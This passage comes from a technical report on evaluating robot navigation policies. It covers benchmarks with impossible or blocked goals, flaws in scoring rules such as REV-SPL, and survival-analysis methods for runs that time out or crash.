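The output p̂ that minimises it is C_miss · p/(C_miss · p + C_false · (1 − p)), which exceeds 50% exactly when responding is worthwhile. This output is no longer an ordinary probability, and in the example with 300 steps left, an output of 50% corresponds to a real chance of 3.2%. Because the output depends on C_miss and C_false, a developer who switched to a more drastic response after training would have to retrain the predictor or convert its output.

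Abandoning the goal requires much stronger evidence than making an escape turn. If giving up on a reachable goal is nine times as bad as continuing towards an unreachable one, the robot should give up only when the probability that the goal is unreachable exceeds 90%. One system can therefore use several thresholds, turning the robot at the first sign of trouble and dropping its goal only after repeated escape attempts have failed.

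Researchers could measure a detector's accuracy in simulation by recording when the shortest-path distance to the goal stops falling and comparing each alarm with that moment. This would give the share of stalls missed, the false alarms per hour and the delay between a stall and its alarm. In object search, where useful exploration can increase that distance, they would also need to check whether the robot was still seeing new areas.

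## Benchmarks that include impossible goals

A robot may be right to abandon its goal after several failed escape attempts. Ordinary tests can't show this because all their goals are reachable, so giving up is always a mistake. Evaluating this decision requires some episodes with unreachable goals and otherwise similar episodes with reachable ones.

### Why most tests leave them out

Benchmark designers have good reasons to remove impossible episodes. Calculating SPL requires the length of the shortest path to the goal, and no such path exists to a sealed room or a missing couch. Impossible goals also cap the success rate below 100%, however good the policy is. If 20 of 100 goals are impossible, a policy that succeeds 72 times has reached 90% of the reachable goals, but its success rate is 72%.

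As a result, most policies cannot report failure. If someone had removed the couch in the search by Gervet and colleagues, the episode could have ended only in a timeout, a wrong stop or too many collisions.

Which of these happens depends on the policy. Milikic and colleagues attribute their policy's wrong stops to its distance estimate, which falls when the camera's view shares visual features with the goal photograph. If the goal photograph showed a kitchen in another building, such a policy might well stop in a similar-looking kitchen.

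Some systems discard evidence that a goal is unreachable. *EMS-Nav* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a robot that chooses its destination on a map. If the planner finds no route there, the robot drives to the nearest reachable point and stops. The attempt then counts as an ordinary failure unless that point meets the success rule, so the score doesn't record that the planner found no route.

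### A sealed room and a missing object

An episode is impossible if the goal is behind a locked door, or if the goal is a couch that someone has removed, but the robot needs different evidence to recognize each case. For the locked door, it must establish that a barrier separates it from the goal. It can do this by running a flood fill on a correct map, without seeing the goal.

For the missing couch, all the doors may be open, and the robot has to look wherever the couch could be. Suppose there is a 50% chance that the couch is in the room. The robot has seen 80% of the places where it could stand, and its detector recognises a visible couch 90% of the time. The chance of missing a couch that is there is 1 − 0.8 × 0.9 = 28%. After an unsuccessful search, the chance that the couch is there after all is

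0.28/(0.28 + 1) ≈ 22%.

Seeing the whole room lowers this to 9%, and a second, independent look at all of it lowers it to 1%. In practice, a detector that misses a couch once is likely to miss it again from the same spot, so the second look should be from a different spot.

To define both kinds of impossibility, a test also has to specify where the object is absent from and how long the route stays blocked, because a plate missing from the kitchen may be in the lounge, and a blocked corridor may clear. In *OSCAR* (2026), a robot that meets a blockage chooses between waiting and taking another route, based on how long similar blockages have lasted. It waits at most 300 s for a person and 1,000 s for a chair.

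### Paired instructions in VLN-NF

In *VLN-NF*, Su, Wang and colleagues (2026) built a benchmark in which some target objects are absent. They started from REVERIE, a set of written instructions that send a robot to an object in a scanned building. For each instruction they kept, they made an impossible version with the same building, starting point and target room, but with an object that the room doesn't contain. For example, in a laundry room with no stool, "turn off the exhaust fan" became "sit on the stool".

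A language model proposed each new object, avoiding everything on the room's object list. An object detector then searched every panoramic image of the room for it. If the detector found the object, the software rejected it and tried another. People checked 5% of the pairs against the same images and found errors in fewer than 2%.

The filtering was strict and kept only 45% of the REVERIE episodes. The test set of unfamiliar buildings has 718 pairs, or 1,436 instructions.

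At each step, the agent can move to a neighbouring viewpoint, stop and name the object it has found, or declare NOT-FOUND. NOT-FOUND applies only to the named room. The same object may be elsewhere in the building, but the agent doesn't have to look for it there.

Pairing prevents an agent from scoring well by always giving the same answer. An agent that always declares NOT-FOUND or always claims success is right in exactly half of the episodes.

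### How REV-SPL scores a search

Su and colleagues wanted a score that does not reward an agent for giving up at the door. Their measure, Reach–Explore–Verify SPL or REV-SPL, is

REV-SPL = (1/N) Σ Rᵢ · Dᵢ · Cᵢ · ℓᵢ/max(pᵢ, ℓᵢ) · min(1, pᵢ/ℓᵢ).

Rᵢ is 1 if the agent reaches the target room, and Dᵢ is 1 if it correctly decides whether the object is there. Cᵢ is the share of the room's listed objects that came into view. pᵢ is the length of the agent's search inside the room, and ℓᵢ is the length of a reference search.

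If the instruction gives a landmark, such as "beside the chair", the reference search route visits the viewpoints in the room from which the original object is visible. Otherwise, each step goes to the neighbouring viewpoint that reveals the most new objects.

The last two factors of the formula equal pᵢ/ℓᵢ for a short search and ℓᵢ/pᵢ for a long one. The following examples use an 8 m reference search and assume that the agent reached the room and decided correctly:

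| Search | Length | Objects seen | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Object absent, thorough search | 8 m | 100% | 1.00 |
| Object absent, agent gives up early | 2 m | 40% | 0.25 × 0.4 = 0.10 |
| Object absent, agent wanders | 24 m | 100% | 0.33 |
| Object present, agent finds it quickly | 2 m | 40% | 0.25 × 0.4 = 0.10 |
| Object present and visible from the door | 0 m | 40% | 0 |

When the object is absent, the formula sensibly gives a low score to an agent that gives up early and happens to be right, and a somewhat higher score to one that wanders.

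The formula fails when the object is present, because it scores possible and impossible episodes the same way. An agent that finds the plate after 2 m has no reason to inspect the rest of the kitchen, yet it scores no better than an agent that gives up too soon. If the plate is visible from the door, a perfect agent scores zero. It would be better to score possible episodes with ordinary SPL and count coverage only when the agent declares NOT-FOUND.

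### ROAM and its 6.1

Su and colleagues' own system, ROAM, works in two stages. First, a network trained on routes to rooms navigates to the named room. A language model then chooses where to look, using image captions, detected objects and an estimate of how much open floor lies in each direction. The system declares FOUND when an object detector's confidence is at least 75%. It can declare NOT-FOUND when its search meets a stopping rule, when no viewpoints remain, or when the search budget runs out.

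The baselines include DUET, a network trained on demonstrations and extended with a NOT-FOUND output, and three systems that prompt a language or vision-language model. The table's fourth column is the third divided by the second.

| System | Reached the room | Reached it and decided correctly | Correct decisions among those that reached it | REV-SPL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NavGPT | 8.2% | 5.4% | 66% | 1.0% |
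| Gemini 2.0 Flash with marked images | 39.4% | 22.0% | 56% | 1.5% |
| MapGPT | 30.0% | 14.0% | 47% | 3.2% |
| DUET | 53.8% | 33.8% | 63% | 4.2% |
| ROAM with GPT-3.5 | 58.6% | 37.6% | 64% | 6.1% |
| ROAM with GPT-4o | 62.6% | 41.4% | 66% | 5.6% |

ROAM's 6.1 is 45% higher than DUET's 4.2, but its gain in correct decisions is only 3.8 points. Nearly all of that gain comes from reaching the room more often. Once inside, ROAM with GPT-3.5 decided correctly 64% of the time and DUET 63%. Always giving the same answer would be right about 50% of the time. The language models are old, so a newer one might decide better.

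The very low scores reflect the measure as much as the agents. ROAM with GPT-3.5 scored only 0.16 points per correct episode (6.1/37.6), although it saw 82% of the objects on average. Its searches must often have been several times longer or shorter than the reference, and some of the short ones may have ended early because the agent found the goal quickly. The GPT-4o version made more correct decisions but scored lower on REV-SPL because its searches were more than twice as long.

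Su and colleagues also examined episodes with possible goals in which ROAM wrongly declared NOT-FOUND. In 55.7% of these cases the robot had failed to reach the room, in 31.0% it had trouble recognising the object, and in 13.3% it had searched badly. ROAM's search stage doesn't start until the robot is in the room, so the failures to reach the room were probably timeouts that counted as NOT-FOUND. If so, a robot that got lost on the way to a missing stool would also be counted as having made the right decision, although it would get no credit for reaching the room.

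### Impossible goals in a sequence of tasks

Cai, Kong and colleagues (2025), in *Vision to Geometry*, test whether a robot can use what it has already seen to recognise an impossible goal. Their benchmark, SEER-Bench, gives the robot several tasks in a row in the same simulated home, and 40% of them are impossible. In the navigation part, they create impossible goals in three ways:

- **Wrong object:** the home contains no object of the named type.
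- **Wrong description:** a "white surfboard near a plant and TV" becomes a black one near a bed and an oven.
- **Wrong photograph:** the goal picture comes from another home.

All three are absent targets, so the benchmark doesn't test closed doors.

Their system, 3DSPMR, combines a vision-language model with a map of what the camera has covered. For each room, it calculates

η = (area of the room already seen)/(total area of the room).

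The system accepts the model's conclusion only if η is high enough in every room relevant to the task. If it hasn't found the target and no unexplored areas remain, it declares the task impossible. The rule is meant to prevent both hasty declarations and endless searching.

The main navigation test has 60 sequences, each with three possible tasks and two impossible ones. One row below is a calculated reference point, not a system that Cai and colleagues tested.

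| System | Tasks completed correctly | Sequences with all five correct |
|---|---|---|
| Modular GOAT | 18.0% | 0% |
| SenseAct-NN, trained by reinforcement learning | 29.3% | 0% |
| GraphEQA | 35.0% | 1.7% |
| PredEQA | 38.3% | 1.7% |
| Explore-Mem | 38.7% | 1.7% |
| *Declares every goal impossible at once (calculated)* | *40.0%* | *0%* |
| 3D-Mem | 52.3% | 5.0% |
| 3DSPMR | 68.0% | 25.0% |

The success formula doesn't require a search, so a robot that declared every goal impossible without moving would get two tasks in five right and outscore five of the seven systems. Reporting scores for possible and impossible tasks separately would reveal this.

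Removing the coverage check from 3DSPMR lowered the share of correct tasks from 68.0% to 56.3% and the number of complete sequences from 15 to 5 out of 60. These totals don't show whether the check helped mainly by catching impossible goals or by keeping the robot from giving up on possible ones.

SenseAct-NN's result is the most relevant to this report but hard to interpret. Under the scoring rules, tasks that exceed their step limit are "categorized as infeasible". If a timeout counts as declaring the goal impossible, some of SenseAct-NN's 29.3% may come from running out of time on impossible goals. If none of its score came from impossible goals, it completed 49% of the possible ones.

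Under the first reading, even a robot that never moved would earn credit. The time limit for a whole sequence is twice the limit for one task, so the robot would time out on the first two tasks and fail the remaining three. Each of the first two has a 40% chance of being impossible, so the robot's expected score is 16%, close to Modular GOAT's 18.0%. A test of failure declarations should count them separately from timeouts.

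### Planners that rarely refuse

SEER-Bench and VLN-NF mostly test agents built around language models. In *The Yes-Man Syndrome*, Yeke, Temirel and colleagues (2026) study how such models respond to a single impossible instruction. They gave each model a photograph of an indoor scene and told it to respond as a robot with a camera and a gripper. The model could describe a plan or abstain by refusing or asking for clarification. Another language model classified the answers, and it agreed with human labels on 97.5% of 200 sample responses.

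The 6,069 instructions cover eight reasons to abstain. The two most relevant here are objects missing from the picture ("give me the rubber duck") and physically impossible actions ("put the keyboard inside the cup").

| Model | Abstained, object missing (1,250 instructions) | Abstained, physically impossible (50 instructions) |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 75.2% | 26% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 59.4% | 4% |
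| Llama 4 Maverick | 47.7% | 8% |
| Gemini Robotics-ER 1.6 | 31.7% | 6% |
| Qwen 3.5 27B | 23.2% | 10% |
| GPT-5.4 | 10.4% | 2% |

More reasoning didn't help the models tested, though newer models may do better. GPT-5.4 Mini abstained on 12.7% of the missing-object instructions with no extra reasoning and on 4.6% at the highest reasoning setting. Yeke and colleagues suggest that longer reasoning leads models to invent workarounds.

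Adding a paragraph to the prompt explaining when to abstain raised Gemini Robotics-ER's abstention rate from 18.2% to 90.8% on 1,000 instructions drawn from the whole benchmark. However, every instruction in the benchmark calls for abstention, so a model that refused everything would score 100%. Without feasible instructions for comparison, it is unclear how much of the gain comes from better judgement and how much from a general reluctance to act.

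These rates don't transfer directly to navigation. The models saw one still image, and an object outside the picture may be in the next room. A robot that can drive should usually go and look for it. The physically impossible instructions concern objects that don't fit into containers, so they don't cover blocked routes.

### Blocked routes with another way round

The R2R-UNO benchmark more closely resembles the problem of a closed door. In *Navigating Beyond Instructions*, Hong, Wang and colleagues (2024) created it by adapting a benchmark in which an agent follows written directions through a network of viewpoints. They blocked one, two or three connections on the described route and used an image generator to add an obstacle, such as a suitcase or a sofa, to the view.

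They blocked only connections whose removal left another route, so every goal stayed reachable. The average route grew from 6 viewpoints to about 8, 10 and 11 as the number of blocked connections rose from none to three. The table gives DUET's success rate in unfamiliar buildings:

| Training | Nothing blocked | One blocked | Two blocked | Three blocked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary routes | 72% | 44% | 31% | 23% |
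| Ordinary and blocked routes | 65% | 65% | 63% | 60% |
| Blocked routes added gradually, with markers for blocked places | 72% | 67% | 65% | 63% |

Blocking a single connection lowered the ordinary agent's success by 28 points, although a detour always existed. Simply adding blocked routes to the training data recovered most of that loss, but it lowered success when nothing was blocked. The average path on unblocked routes also grew from 16.7 to 25.0 m, so the agent apparently took detours it didn't need.

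The third method avoided most of these losses. It gradually increased the share of blocked routes and added a placeholder to the agent's map for the place behind each obstacle, which helped the agent recognise when it had got round it.

These results suggest that tests of failure declarations need blocked routes to reachable goals as well as unreachable goals. A robot that declares failure at every blocked doorway would score very well in a test where every blockage makes the goal unreachable, but it would be wrong throughout R2R-UNO, where the goal always stays reachable. The procedure used to block routes in R2R-UNO could also produce the unreachable cases. It already identifies connections that can be removed without cutting off the goal, so blocking one of the other connections on the route would make the goal unreachable.

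### A robot that can ask for help

*InFeR* (Wang, Loo and Hsu, 2025) includes dead ends and unreachable goals in its tests of controllers for a four-legged robot. The controllers learned by imitating 30 hours of human driving. In these tests, the correct response to a dead end, or to a photograph of a goal that isn't locally reachable, is to ask a person for help.

The robot detects trouble by measuring how unusual its camera images are. During training, the network learns to compress each normal image into a code close to a standard bell curve. An image whose code lies too far from that curve triggers an alarm. The developers based the alarm threshold on normal drives they had set aside. After an alarm, the robot backs up or turns away from the part of the image that caused it. If the alarm continues after repeated attempts, the robot stops and asks for help.

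This makes it possible to declare failure without any examples of failure in the training data. But the alarm measures unfamiliarity, not whether the goal can be reached. It may go off in a strange-looking corridor that leads to the goal, and it may fail to go off at an ordinary closed door that looks much like the doors in the training drives.

### What exists for reinforcement-learning policies

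There is little direct evidence on how reinforcement-learning policies handle impossible goals. SenseAct-NN has a single success rate that combines possible and impossible goals. The other relevant experiments were in small grid worlds, where learned estimators helped agents avoid unreachable intermediate targets.

*Brain-Inspired Planning for Better Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes how to add such an estimator to several existing planners. One of them, Director, generates its own intermediate goals, some of which may be unreachable. The paper proposes rejecting these and generating others. A robot that a person has sent to a particular room can't replace the goal, so it would need to report the rejection.

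A value estimate alone is also a poor basis for that report. If a door is open on one day in twenty, the theorem on unreachable goals that Yang and colleagues give in *SUN* doesn't apply, and the goal behind the door keeps a small positive value. Before the robot has seen the door, that value averages over open and closed days.

None of these studies scores whether a reinforcement-learning policy signals failure when the only door on the way to its goal coordinate is closed, though such a test would not be hard to build.

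### The open-and-closed-doorway test

A benchmark can include impossible goals by placing the goal in a room with one door on a simulated floor plan and running each episode twice, with the door open and with it closed. Both runs should use the same start, goal, step budget and random numbers for the disturbances. A flood fill on the true map should confirm that the goal is reachable only when the door is open.

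The policy needs an extra action, "declare unreachable", which ends the episode. If the policy was trained without that action, a separate stall rule can declare the goal unreachable, but the results then measure the policy and the rule together.

If the policy always picks its most likely action, the two runs in a pair should be identical until the robot's sensors first detect a difference at the door, so any declaration before then is a guess.

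Three measurements cover the decision:

- **Correct declarations:** the share of closed-door episodes in which the robot declares the goal unreachable.
- **False declarations:** the share of open-door episodes in which it does so.
- **Steps spent:** the number of steps before a closed-door episode ends.

The following results are invented. They compare a policy that can't declare failure with the same policy using a patient stall rule and a hasty one, on 200 pairs with a 500-step budget.

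| Invented example | No declaration | Patient rule | Hasty rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Door open: arrived | 180 | 168 | 110 |
| Door open: false declaration | 0 | 22 | 85 |
| Door open: timeout or collision | 20 | 10 | 5 |
| Door closed: correct declaration | 0 | 170 | 192 |
| Door closed: timeout or collision | 200 | 30 | 8 |
| Door closed: median steps spent | 500 | 210 | 60 |
| Both runs of the pair correct | 0 | 145 | 104 |

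An ordinary benchmark would run only the open-door episodes and rank the policy without declarations first, with 90% success. Running only the closed-door episodes would rank the hasty rule first, since it is right 96% of the time and wastes the fewest steps. Counting the pairs in which both runs end correctly ranks the patient rule first.

Even the patient rule's declarations would be less reliable in practice, where impossible goals are rarer than in this test. Su and colleagues cite a study in which people misremembered an object's location in about one trial in seven. If one goal in seven were unreachable, 700 trips would produce about 85 correct declarations that a goal is unreachable and 66 false ones, so only 56% would be correct.

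If the policy learns the declaration itself, its rewards determine how cautious it becomes. Suppose arrival earns 1, a correct declaration earns r and a false one costs c. Let p be the probability that the door is closed. Ignoring time costs, and assuming that the robot must either declare now or keep trying until the episode ends, declaring is better if

p · r − (1 − p) · c > 1 − p, or p > (1 + c)/(1 + c + r).

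With r = c = 1, the robot should declare once it is 67% sure, and a larger penalty c raises that threshold. A robot that can declare later has more reason to wait and check the door again.

The test also needs a third version, with the door closed and a longer route to the goal open. This would catch a policy that treats the goal as unreachable whenever a door is closed.

Testers can then repeat the same episodes under disturbances. False lidar echoes in an open doorway could make a robot declare a reachable goal unreachable, while lost beams could keep it driving at a closed door. Wheels that fall short of their commands could trigger a stall rule even when the door is open. A two-by-two test of sensor noise and actuator error, run with the door open and closed, has eight cells, or 1,600 episodes at 200 per cell.

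## Statistics for runs that do not finish

A test on a real robot often has only 20 runs per condition, and several may end in a timeout. How researchers count those runs can affect which policy appears better.

### Twenty runs of two policies

In this invented example, a slow policy and a fast policy each make 20 runs to goals at similar distances. Lab time is short, so ten randomly chosen runs of each policy have a 60 s time limit and the other ten have a 120 s limit.

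| Ending | Slow policy | Fast policy |
|---|---|---|
| Arrived | 12: two at 30 s, three at 40 s, three at 50 s, two at 80 s, two at 100 s | 13: five at 20 s, five at 30 s, three at 40 s |
| Collided | 2: one at 20 s, one at 35 s | 7: three at 10 s, four at 25 s |
| Timed out | 6: four at 60 s, two at 120 s | 0 |

The success rates are 12/20 = 60% and 13/20 = 65%. A confidence interval shows how uncertain such a rate is. For an observed rate p̂ from n runs, the Wilson interval is

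(p̂ + z²/2n ± z√(p̂(1 − p̂)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n),

with z = 1.96 for 95% confidence. For the slow policy this gives (0.600 + 0.096 ± 0.235)/1.192, or 39% to 78%. For the fast policy it gives 43% to 82%. The fast policy's five-point lead is therefore very weak evidence that it is better.

A simpler interval, p̂ ± 1.96√(p̂(1 − p̂)/n), is unreliable when p̂ is near 0% or 100%. After 20 successes in 20 runs, its width is zero, while the Wilson interval runs from 84% to 100%.

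### Two ways to average the time

The mean time over successful runs only is 690/12 = 57.5 s for the slow policy and 370/13 = 28.5 s for the fast one. This mean can rise when a policy succeeds more often. If all the slow policy's runs had stopped at 60 s, it would have had eight successes with a mean of 41.3 s. The longer limit allowed four more successes, which raised the mean to 57.5 s.

Another option is to count each timeout at its limit. Leaving out the collisions, the slow policy's mean is then

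(690 + 4 × 60 + 2 × 120)/18 = 65.0 s.

The fast policy had no timeouts, so its mean stays at 28.5 s. The 65.0 s underestimates the mean arrival time, because a robot that timed out at 60 s would have needed more than 60 s to arrive. Adding the collisions at the moment of impact would lower the mean further, to 61.3 s, because it would count early crashes as fast arrivals.

A single timeout can raise the mean step count substantially if the limit is long. Dong, Saint-Germain and colleagues (2026), in *A Schema Bounded Language Model for Refining Robot Policies*, tested simulated robots that combine language models with reinforcement learning. In one of their four configurations, 89 of 90 runs succeeded, taking an average of 72.7 steps. Including the one timeout at its 1,000-step limit would raise the mean to 83.0.

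The mean excludes the timeout, but the average over the slowest tenth of runs includes it. The complete system had the lowest mean, 56.3 steps, but a version without reinforcement learning did better on the slowest tenth, averaging 127.3 steps against the complete system's 151.8.

### The Kaplan-Meier arrival curve

A run that timed out at 60 s still provides information, namely that its arrival time exceeds 60 s. The Kaplan-Meier estimator uses this information without guessing the missing time. It estimates the share of runs that have not arrived by time t as

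S(t) = product of (1 − dⱼ/nⱼ) over all arrival times tⱼ ≤ t,

where dⱼ is the number of arrivals at tⱼ and nⱼ is the number of runs still in the count just before. The arrival curve is F(t) = 1 − S(t). A timed-out run leaves the count at its limit. A collided run stays in the count permanently, because its arrival time is infinite. For the slow policy:

| Time | Runs in the count | Arrivals | Share not yet arrived | Arrival curve |
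|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 s | 20 | 2 | 1.00 × 18/20 = 0.90 | 10% |
| 40 s | 18 | 3 | 0.90 × 15/18 = 0.75 | 25% |
| 50 s | 15 | 3 | 0.75 × 12/15 = 0.60 | 40% |
| 60 s | 12 | 0; four runs time out | 0.60 | 40% |
| 80 s | 8 | 2 | 0.60 × 6/8 = 0.45 | 55% |
| 100 s | 6 | 2 | 0.45 × 4/6 = 0.30 | 70% |

The estimate of 70% within 120 s is higher than the success rate of 60% because four of the failed runs had a time limit of only 60 s. If every run had the same limit, the curve's value at that limit would equal the ordinary success rate.

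The calculation assumes independent censoring, meaning that the runs cut off at 60 s would have continued much like the others. Choosing the time limits at random makes this assumption reasonable here. It would fail if an operator stopped runs early because they looked hopeless.

### Collisions need their own treatment

Censoring collisions too would overestimate the chance of arrival, because a crashed robot can't arrive later. *Statistical analysis of arthroplasty data*, a set of guidelines for joint-replacement registries, describes the same problem. Censoring deaths overestimates the risk of a second operation, because a patient who has died can't need one.

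The estimated share of arrivals within 120 s depends on the treatment:

| Treatment of collisions | Slow policy | Fast policy |
|---|---|---|
| Censored at the crash | 81% | 100% |
| Infinite arrival time | 70% | 65% |
| Cumulative incidence | 73% | 65% |

Censoring collisions makes the fast policy appear certain to arrive, even though it crashed in 7 of 20 runs. This happens because its last three uncensored runs all arrived, and the estimator treats the crashed runs as if they would have arrived too.

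The infinite-time rule gives a much better estimate, but it is slightly too low for the slow policy. One of that policy's two collided runs had a 60 s limit but stays in the count after 60 s, while the four runs that timed out leave it. Collided runs then make up 2 of the 8 runs in the count, although they were 2 of the 12 that had not arrived by 60 s.

Cumulative incidence avoids this error, and Putter and Andersen (2026) recommend it in *No cure for cure models* when one event rules out another. By 60 s, 40% of the slow policy's runs had arrived, 10% had crashed and 50% were still going. Of the six runs that continued past 60 s, four arrived, so the estimated cumulative incidence of arrival is 40% + 50% × 4/6 = 73%.

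This reverses the comparison, as a longer time limit did in the queue example. The fast policy does better on success rate, both means, and arrivals within 60 s (65% against 40%). The slow policy does better on arrivals within 120 s (73% against 65%), but the part of its curve after 60 s is based on only six runs.

### PhAIL and its rule for failures

*PhAIL* (Arkhangelskiy, 2026) uses such curves to compare four policies for robot arms that move objects from one bin to another. All four policies learned the task by imitating the same 449 demonstrations. Here, the time to move one item replaces the arrival time.

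PhAIL censors timeouts because they indicate that "the policy was working when we stopped watching it". It assigns an infinite time to unrecoverable failures: items lost outside the workspace, items dropped and not collected by the end, and attempts that triggered a safety stop. This distinction matters because 64% to 89% of episodes, depending on the policy, ended in a timeout.

The same data put three different policies first:

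| Measure | GR00T | OpenPI | ACT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Item moved within 30 s | **51%** | 47% | 44% |
| Speed relative to a human operator | 13.3% | **13.8%** | 10.5% |
| Chance of beating the operator's time on an item | 9.5% | 10.0% | **13.4%** |

Relative speed is the operator's mean time divided by the policy's, with any time above 240 s counted as 240 s. ACT had more very fast successes than GR00T and OpenPI but fell behind them later, so its curve crosses theirs. GR00T and OpenPI were too close to separate statistically, and SmolVLA was clearly the worst of the four policies.

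PhAIL enters infinite times directly into the Kaplan-Meier formula, so its estimates can have the same small bias as the 70% estimate above. Its censoring may also not be fully independent, because items in an episode share a time budget and their times are strongly correlated. A slow episode leaves less time for its last item, which is likely to be slow too.

### An unreachable goal is not a slow run

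The reason for censoring timeouts does not apply when the goal is unreachable. A robot may still be driving in front of a closed door blocking the way to the goal when its time runs out, but it would never arrive, even with more time.

Suppose the slow policy's four timeouts at 60 s all occurred because a door was closed. The 73% estimate counts two-thirds of them as arriving by 120 s, when none could. Assigning them infinite arrival times lowers the estimate to 12/20 = 60%. For the 16 reachable goals alone, the rate is 12/16 = 75%. A report should include both 60%, the success rate over all requested goals, and 75%, which measures the policy only on goals it could reach.

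PhAIL's rule allows for this in principle, since it assigns infinite times to states from which a policy cannot recover. To apply it, someone has to know that the door was closed or that the policy was caught in a permanent loop.

Medical statisticians face a similar problem with patients who will never relapse. In the model that Yuen and Musta (2026), in *Testing for Sufficient Follow‐Up in Survival Data With a Cure Fraction*, use, only a share p of patients can have the event, so

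F(t) = p · Fᵤ(t),

where Fᵤ is the curve for those who can. For a robot, p is the level at which the arrival curve flattens out, and a study can estimate it only if it lasts long enough. Yuen and Musta propose calling a study long enough when the remaining chance of a later event is very small, for example below 1% among those who can have one.

Even a long flat stretch in an arrival curve can mislead. Putter and Andersen simulated 5,000 patients, none of whom were cured, with a risk that rose and fell in a regular cycle. When follow-up ended between times 2 and 3, the curves levelled off with roughly 55% apparently cured, and formal tests supported that conclusion. When follow-up ended between times 6 and 7, the figure fell to about 25%. A robot waiting at a door that opens once an hour could produce the same false plateau in a 30-minute test. A flat arrival curve is therefore a reason to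 look for a blocked route, but it can't prove that one exists.

### Survival curves as part of the robot's planner

*OSCAR* uses Kaplan-Meier curves to decide whether the robot should wait or take another route, with a separate curve for each kind of obstacle (people, chairs, bins and cardboard tubes). Its planner follows a graph of known routes and is not a reinforcement-learning policy. When the robot stops waiting and takes another route, it doesn't see when the obstacle clears, so it records the clearance time as censored.

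At a blockage, the planner chooses the waiting time W with the smallest expected time to the goal:

J(W) = Σ pⱼ · A_clear(tⱼ) + S(W) · A_avoid(W), summed over clearance times tⱼ ≤ W.

Here pⱼ is the probability that the obstacle clears at tⱼ, and S(W) is the probability that it is still there after W. A_clear is the total time to the goal if the route clears, and A_avoid is the total time if the robot has to detour. Both include the wait.

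Suppose an obstacle is equally likely to clear after 10 s or 200 s. From the blockage, the direct route takes 40 s and the detour takes 100 s. Waiting up to 10 s before taking the detour takes 0.5 × 50 + 0.5 × 110 = 80 s on average, compared with 100 s for leaving at once and 0.5 × 50 + 0.5 × 240 = 145 s for waiting until the obstacle clears. The robot should therefore wait up to 10 s and take the detour if the obstacle is still there.

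Discarding the censored times would make obstacles seem less persistent, because the robot is most likely to miss the end of long blockages. In one test, the true mean remaining time was 246.1 s. The planner estimated 241.4 s when it used the censored observations and 205.8 s when it discarded them.

The main simulation averaged 100 repetitions of 1,000 episodes. An episode failed if the robot had not arrived after 3,600 s, and each failure counted as 3,600 s in the mean.

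| Planner | Success rate | Mean time, failures counted as 3,600 s |
|---|---|---|
| True clearance probabilities known | 100% | 159.3 s |
| OSCAR | 100% | 160.7 s |
| Wait for people, detour for everything else | 100% | 210.5 s |
| Always wait | 100% | 218.2 s |
| Always detour | 100% | 264.7 s |
| Greedy CTP | 13.1% | 3,135.7 s |

Greedy CTP never returns to a connection it has found blocked during an episode, so it can end up with no route to the goal. Its failures, 86.9% of episodes at 3,600 s each, account for 3,128.4 s of the mean. The remaining 7.3 s comes from the 13.1% of episodes that succeeded, so those took only about 56 s on average, or between roughly 40 and 70 s allowing for rounding. A mean over successful runs only would therefore rank the worst planner first.

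The gap looks so large because each failure counts as 3,600 s, the time limit, but the ranking doesn't depend on that exact value. Greedy CTP would still come last if each failure counted as 300 s.

In 50 episodes on a real robot in a university atrium, OSCAR's time to the goal fell with experience to about 200 s, which was faster than always waiting. The researchers placed and removed most obstacles on a schedule drawn from the simulator. In ordinary use, censoring may not be independent of how long a blockage lasts. If people linger longest where a detour is short, the robot will leave those places soonest and rarely observe how long the blockage lasts.

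### How many runs a comparison needs

To distinguish success rates p₁ and p₂ with 5% significance and an 80% chance of detecting the difference, each policy needs about

n = [1.96√(2p̄(1 − p̄)) + 0.84√(p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂))]² / (p₁ − p₂)²

independent runs, where p̄ is the average of the two rates. For 60% and 70%, n is 356, the figure that Gao, Gautam and colleagues (2026), in *Physical AI*, a survey of robot learning, also give. Distinguishing 60% from 80% takes about 80 runs per policy, and distinguishing 60% from 65% takes about 1,470.

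Rare collisions are just as hard to measure. After n runs without a collision, the true collision rate could still be as high as 1 − 0.05^(1/n) at 95% confidence, which is 13.9% after 20 runs and 5.8% after 50.

Running both policies on the same episodes can reduce the number of runs needed. A standard formula for paired tests gives 312 pairs to detect a 5-point difference if the policies disagree on 10% of episodes, and 783 if they disagree on 25%. Arkhangelskiy applies this formula but reports 600 to 1,500 "paired rollouts", which matches these results only if each pair counts as two runs.

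Comparing whole curves can require even fewer runs. In PhAIL, a test based on the largest gap between two curves had at least an 80% chance of separating GR00T from ACT with 25 episodes per policy for each of four objects. Comparing success within 30 s or 60 s did not reach that level with 30 episodes. However, the test shows only that two curves differ. If they cross, the tester has to decide which part of the curves matters.

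Researchers should also fix the number of runs in advance, because stopping as soon as one policy is ahead produces too many false winners. The *Physical AI* survey describes a sequential test that allows early stopping while controlling this error, and reduces the number of trials by up to 32%.

### Training seeds and repeated episodes

More test episodes make the result for one trained policy more precise. They can't show how well the training method works in general, because the same method produces a different policy with each training seed (the number that fixes the random choices made during training).

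In *Closed-Loop Physics-Based Manipulation Evaluation at a Commodity Price*, Kshirsagar and Rypkema (2026) trained an imitation policy for a simulated robot arm three times, changing only the seed. On the same 195 scenes, the three policies succeeded in 5.1%, 11.8% and 2.6% of runs. The standard deviation of these rates is 4.8 points, whereas chance alone would produce only about 1.8 points with 195 runs per policy.

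If σ is the true spread between seeds, m the number of seeds and n the number of test episodes per seed, the standard error of the method's average success rate is

√(σ²/m + p(1 − p)/(mn)).

Here σ is about 4.4 points, so three seeds with 195 episodes each give a standard error of 2.7 points. Unlimited testing of those three policies would lower it only to 2.6. Ten seeds with 60 episodes each would use almost the same number of test runs and lower the standard error to 1.7, but would require seven more training runs. Three seeds give only a rough estimate of σ, but the advantage of more seeds is clear.

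Repeated test runs may also contain less information than their number suggests. Suppose a tester uses 20 pairs of start and goal, runs each pair ten times, and finds a correlation of 0.5 between runs of the same pair. The 200 runs are then worth only

200/(1 + 9 × 0.5) ≈ 36

independent ones. The scenarios in *RoboVAST* that failed all 20 times show how strong this correlation can be. In the tests by Dong and colleagues, the robots kept learning from one round to the next and always began in the same places. They therefore describe their 90 results per configuration as correlated and don't present them as a significance test.

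### Many disturbances and few runs

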